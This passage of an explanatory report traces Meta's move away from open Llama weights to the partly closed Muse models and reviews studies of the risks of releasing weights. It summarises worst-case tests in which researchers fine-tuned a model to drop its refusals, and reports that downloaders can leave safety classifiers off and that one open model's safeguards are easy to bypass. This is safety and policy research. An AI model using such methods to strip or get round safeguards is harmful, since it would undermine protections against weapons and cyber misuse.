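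The reorganisation also changed FAIR's work. According to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Meta split the new unit into four teams in August 2025. One was FAIR. Wang led another, TBD Lab, which took over the Llama models. LeCun told the June 2026 audience that in late 2024 he had suggested a similar group between FAIR and the product-minded Llama team, so that FAIR could concentrate on ambitious long-term projects. Zuckerberg created the group, but LeCun said Meta then pushed FAIR to contribute to it, which drew FAIR into short-term goals. He said there were also "ideas" about being less open and restricting publications, which he disliked.

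LeCun left at the end of 2025 to found a company, AMI Labs. The other reasons he gave were that the best uses for his research lay in industries that did not interest Meta, and that he could raise the money elsewhere. He said he was not bitter and was still on good terms with Zuckerberg. He did not say whether Meta had adopted the limits on publishing, so his account is evidence of pressure on FAIR but not of a ban.

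### The partial return of 2026

On 10 August 2026, more than a year after Llama 4, Meta returned to open weights for its main family of language models with Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion weights, and Meta compressed it to run on a personal computer with one graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta trained it on data generated by its closed Muse Spark models. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version* quotes Meta as saying that it released the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits commercial use and lacks Llama's restrictions on who can use the model and for what.

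The same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He again warned against concentrated power, and added that America must lead in open models because foreign laboratories had advantages, such as fewer limits on training data. He opposed restricting access to foreign models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, saw a possible attempt to regain momentum after weaker models and to reassure investors. PPC Land observed that the essay never mentions advertising, the source of Meta's income. In 2024, Zuckerberg had cited that income as part of the reason Meta could afford to give models away.

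Most of the essay's argument is for giving everyone access to powerful AI, which Meta could do through a free assistant on its own servers, without releasing any weights. Zuckerberg promised only "some" open models. On 12 October, Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, its most capable models, but did not release their weights. Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open model by some margin, though behind the best Chinese ones. He thought it was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although Meta had already launched version 1.3.

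| Model | Released | Who can download the weights | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers, until the leak | Noncommercial research |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Anyone who accepts the licence | Commercial use, except for the largest companies without permission |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Anyone who accepts the licence, outside the EU | Commercial use, with similar conditions |
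| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Nobody | Access through Meta |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Anyone | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | Nobody | Access through Meta |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Anyone who accepts the licence | Free for many developers, with conditions |

The licence for Muse Spark Open is stricter than Glimmer's. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions only "limited commercial terms". According to Lambert, companies that deploy the model and take in more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate agreement, products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a list of permitted uses. These conditions also cover the model's output and models derived from it. He expected many developers to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

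Safety may help explain why Meta kept Muse Wonder Full closed. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* that Meta could not rule out a high risk that the model would help with chemical or biological weapons if it ran without safeguards. Some of those safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Meta can run them on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave them off. Meta therefore gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training, which becomes part of the weights. Meta said the model met the thresholds for release and promised a full evaluation report later.

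Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a senior executive, either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk, now approves each advanced model after a risk assessment, whether the release is open or closed. The framework lists transparency as a major benefit of sharing papers and weights, much as FAIR did, but makes the release of weights depend on the assessment. In August Zuckerberg added that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them.

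### What remained of FAIR's practice

FAIR still exists, and in June 2026 Rob Fergus was its head, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*. That month Meta made Dawn Song, a computer-security researcher, its vice-president of AI research, the title Pineau had held. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, reports that Song is interested in agents that are "economically valuable". That aim is more commercial than the research Bordes had praised, which had no product in view.

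Meta continues to publish research, though it does not always make clear what comes from FAIR. Meta's *Solving Open Research Problems Together* (2026), published under the name Meta AI Research, presents six mathematics papers that mathematicians wrote with help from Muse Spark. FAIR's image models have stayed open. New versions of DINO, which learns to represent images without labels, and SAM, which picks out objects in images, came out with downloadable weights in the second half of 2025. Meta's *Reimagining Independence* describes how the University of Pittsburgh uses both in robots that assist disabled people. In September 2025 FAIR released the weights of Code World Model, a language model for research on writing code, although Meta had by then stopped adding to its main Llama line. In late November 2026 Meta again called open science critical to medical research and said it was funding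 academics who adapt its open models.

FAIR's research models stayed open when Meta closed its main language model, which is the best evidence that Llama's openness was a separate business decision from Llama 2 onwards. The first LLaMA followed FAIR's practice closely, including the gated licence. With Llama 2, Meta's leaders took over the decision and wrote the terms with competitors in mind. When Meta's commercial position changed, they stopped releasing the main model's weights. FAIR's researchers built the first LLaMA, and LeCun was among those who pressed Zuckerberg to open Llama 2, but none of them could keep Llama's successor open once Zuckerberg had decided against it.

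## What studies show about the risks of releasing model weights

The usual case for open research concerns methods and results, where other researchers can find errors and publish corrections. Nobody can recall a paper or a set of weights once it is released, but someone who wants to misuse a paper still needs the skill, data and computing power to build a working system from it. Having the weights saves them most of that work. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the hardware to run it rented for about $4 an hour.

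Releasing weights also ends most of the developer's control over a model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can stop distributing a model but cannot revoke existing copies, and normally cannot see how people use them. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor for misuse, block users and correct a fault for everyone at once. With open weights, a correction reaches only the users who install it, and some will refuse because safety updates often remove abilities. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Gated access, which Meta used for OPT-175B, works only while every approved applicant keeps the weights private. That can fail quickly, as it did when LLaMA leaked.

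The developer's loss of control also has benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to an outside company. Researchers can study the same version for years, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. They can also run experiments that need a model without safety filters.

### Whether building a threat teaches the defence

Bordes's argument that making deepfakes teaches researchers to detect them extends to releasing weights only if release helps defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues borrowed a test for this from the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who asked:

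- whether attackers and defenders would probably have obtained the knowledge anyway
- how well each side can understand and apply it
- how many more people will work on defences after publication
- whether effective fixes exist
- how easily those fixes reach everyone who needs them

Releasing ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers often find flaws without help, patches usually remove those flaws completely, and automatic updates deliver the patches. Large AI models are riskier to release because few attackers could afford to train one themselves, fixes are often partial because nobody fully understands how the models work, and the maker cannot update other people's copies. Seger and colleagues therefore tentatively concluded that releasing highly capable models would favour attackers more than releasing software does, though they expected the balance to vary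 with the model and its use.

Bordes's argument is mainly about whether a defence exists, and it does not settle the other conditions. He applied it only to deepfakes. In the interviews and speeches described earlier, he took no position on the risks of releasing weights.

### Two positions on release

Seger, then at the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, and her co-authors argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to release, at least at first. They were concerned about models that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet that capable. Because a release cannot be undone, they wanted developers to assess beforehand how attackers might alter a model. They preferred that developers release risky models in stages or give access only to selected researchers and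 auditors.

Kapoor, of Princeton, and Bommasani, of Stanford, argued with 23 co-authors that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. For example, a language model may give accurate information about a dangerous virus, but it adds little risk if the same information is easy to find on the web. The co-authors included Pineau and Dawn Song, who is now at Meta, but not Bordes. The paper notes that its views are not necessarily those of the authors' employers.

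Kapoor's and Seger's groups both accept that release is irreversible, that licence terms will not stop malicious users, and that openness has benefits. They differ mainly over what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor's group wanted evidence that open models add to a risk before anyone concludes that they do. Seger's group thought some harms would be so severe that developers should hold a model back before the evidence is complete. Waiting for evidence may mean getting it too late, while holding models back early relies on forecasts of what they will be able to do, which are hard to check in advance.

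Both papers predate current models by more than two years, so their methods have aged better than their estimates of the danger.

### How to assess marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues divided the assessment into six steps. One of their two worked examples was the use of AI to find security flaws in software automatically:

1. **Identify the threat.** The attackers might be lone hackers, small groups or states, with very different resources.
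2. **Estimate the risk without open models.** Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws. They also had a natural advantage, since they need only one flaw and defenders must deal with them all.
3. **List the existing defences.** Defenders could search their own software first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build several layers of protection so that one flaw does not expose the whole system.
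4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024 the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a company can hardly tell an attacker's request from a security tester's.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** They could use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
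6. **State the assumptions.** The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Following the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open image models, some of which ran on a phone, had made such images much easier to produce, and victims had already suffered clear harm.

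The group also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. The incomplete studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong. The method's inventors acknowledged that it does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot settle whether to release a model, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has yet thought of.

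The cybersecurity result depended heavily on the last step. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build working cyberattacks by itself and that its safeguards were easy to bypass. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in how open models compare with them. Even so, anyone applying the six steps today would have to replace the evidence from 2024 and could well reach a different answer.

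### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Developers used to test mainly whether a model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a model that others can alter. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger one. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They fine-tuned one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, both without the usual refusals. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen).

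Fine-tuning considerably improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3 on every internal test but one, where it led by one point. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

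In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but neither it nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

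According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well, and Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of release to be small.

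The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss. The other open models might have scored higher with the same treatment, which would have made gpt-oss's contribution look even smaller. The worst-case estimate is less reliable, because the training sets were small and the tools simple, and a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model. Such a test can show that a model is at least this dangerous, but it cannot rule out that someone will make it more dangerous. It also covers only the methods available in 2025, and the weights will still be in circulation when attackers have better methods.

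Wallace and colleagues also advised developers to consider both marginal risk and the absolute level of risk, because small increases can add up. If each new open model scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skills, no single release looks important, but after ten releases the best open model scores 20 points higher.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Safeguards that developers add to a finished model tend to be shallow. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford studied whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on all the data and others on data without texts related to biological threats. To avoid handling real weapons knowledge, they tested the models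 on related but fairly harmless biology.

A filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In one version of the experiment, the team removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In another, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

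The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example from a web search. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped against this, but no combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training and supplied information together. They noted that a model adds little in such cases if its user could have run the search unaided. This marginal-risk argument is weaker when the user could find the text but not understand it.

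The experiment is good evidence that the choice of training data can protect a model, because the models differed in little else. It is weaker evidence about real weapons, since it used small models and multiple-choice questions about knowledge that stands in for weapons expertise. The team noted that an attacker who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run thousands. They expected good data to be harder to obtain than more training, as the dataset they used had cost its makers more than $200,000.

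OpenAI had tried a milder version of the same idea, roughly halving the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training. It found no substantial effect when it compared the model with a similar one trained on the full amount. A model may learn a fact almost as well from half the texts that mention it, so filtering probably has to be thorough to work. O'Brien and colleagues thought that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxic language. They did not test it on hacking, which draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming and would be difficult to filter out without also making the model worse at programming.

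### The International AI Safety Report

The broadest review of the evidence is Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. Yoshua Bengio, under whom Bordes once worked in Montreal, led more than 100 experts. Advisers were nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Its authors include people from both sides of the earlier argument, among them Seger, Kapoor and Bommasani. According to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the experts found that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limits, and that misuse was harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. They recommended strengthening society's defences, including critical infrastructure.

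The report reviews existing research, so it can show where experts agree but cannot fill gaps in the evidence. One of the largest remaining gaps is how much harm open models have added in practice.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Later estimates of the lag are shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured it from the day a publicly available closed model first reached each major open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model,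 so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

The gap appears to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimated that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. An earlier analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a lag of four to seven months for two other models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has widened again. Such comparisons also leave out models that companies keep to themselves, as Raschka noted, and they do not measure harm.

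People use the short lag between closed models and similar open ones to argue both for and against restrictions. Uren draws one conclusion in the title of a 2026 security newsletter on the legal site Lawfare, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Anthropic at first gave Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected defenders. If anyone can soon download something similar, restricting the closed model achieves little, and one more open release adds little risk.

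The contrary argument is that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues said that the limited release of Mythos gave defenders time to find and repair flaws before malicious users had comparable models. According to The Decoder, the UK institute warned that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to do this.

The two arguments can both be correct because they address different decisions. Releasing a model that is no better than existing open ones adds little risk. The developer of the best open model cannot make that argument, because its release shortens the lag. A risk assessment before release, such as Meta now requires, matters most for a model that would be the best open one.

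People still dispute whether the feared harm has arrived. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalled arguing, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that there was little public sign of the disaster some people had predicted. A wave of critical security flaws and reports of hacking came in October 2026. Lambert largely kept his view but wrote that he was "nervous about it", and gave more credit to those who had forecast a period of instability. He stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

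A few weeks without incident are weak evidence of safety, and a rise in reported flaws is ambiguous because defenders use the same kinds of model to find and report them. Finding a flaw first also gives defenders a less secure head start than it used to. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after the fixes became public but before they reached users. To measure how much open models have added to the risk, investigators would need to know which model each attacker used, and the developers of open models usually have no records of this.
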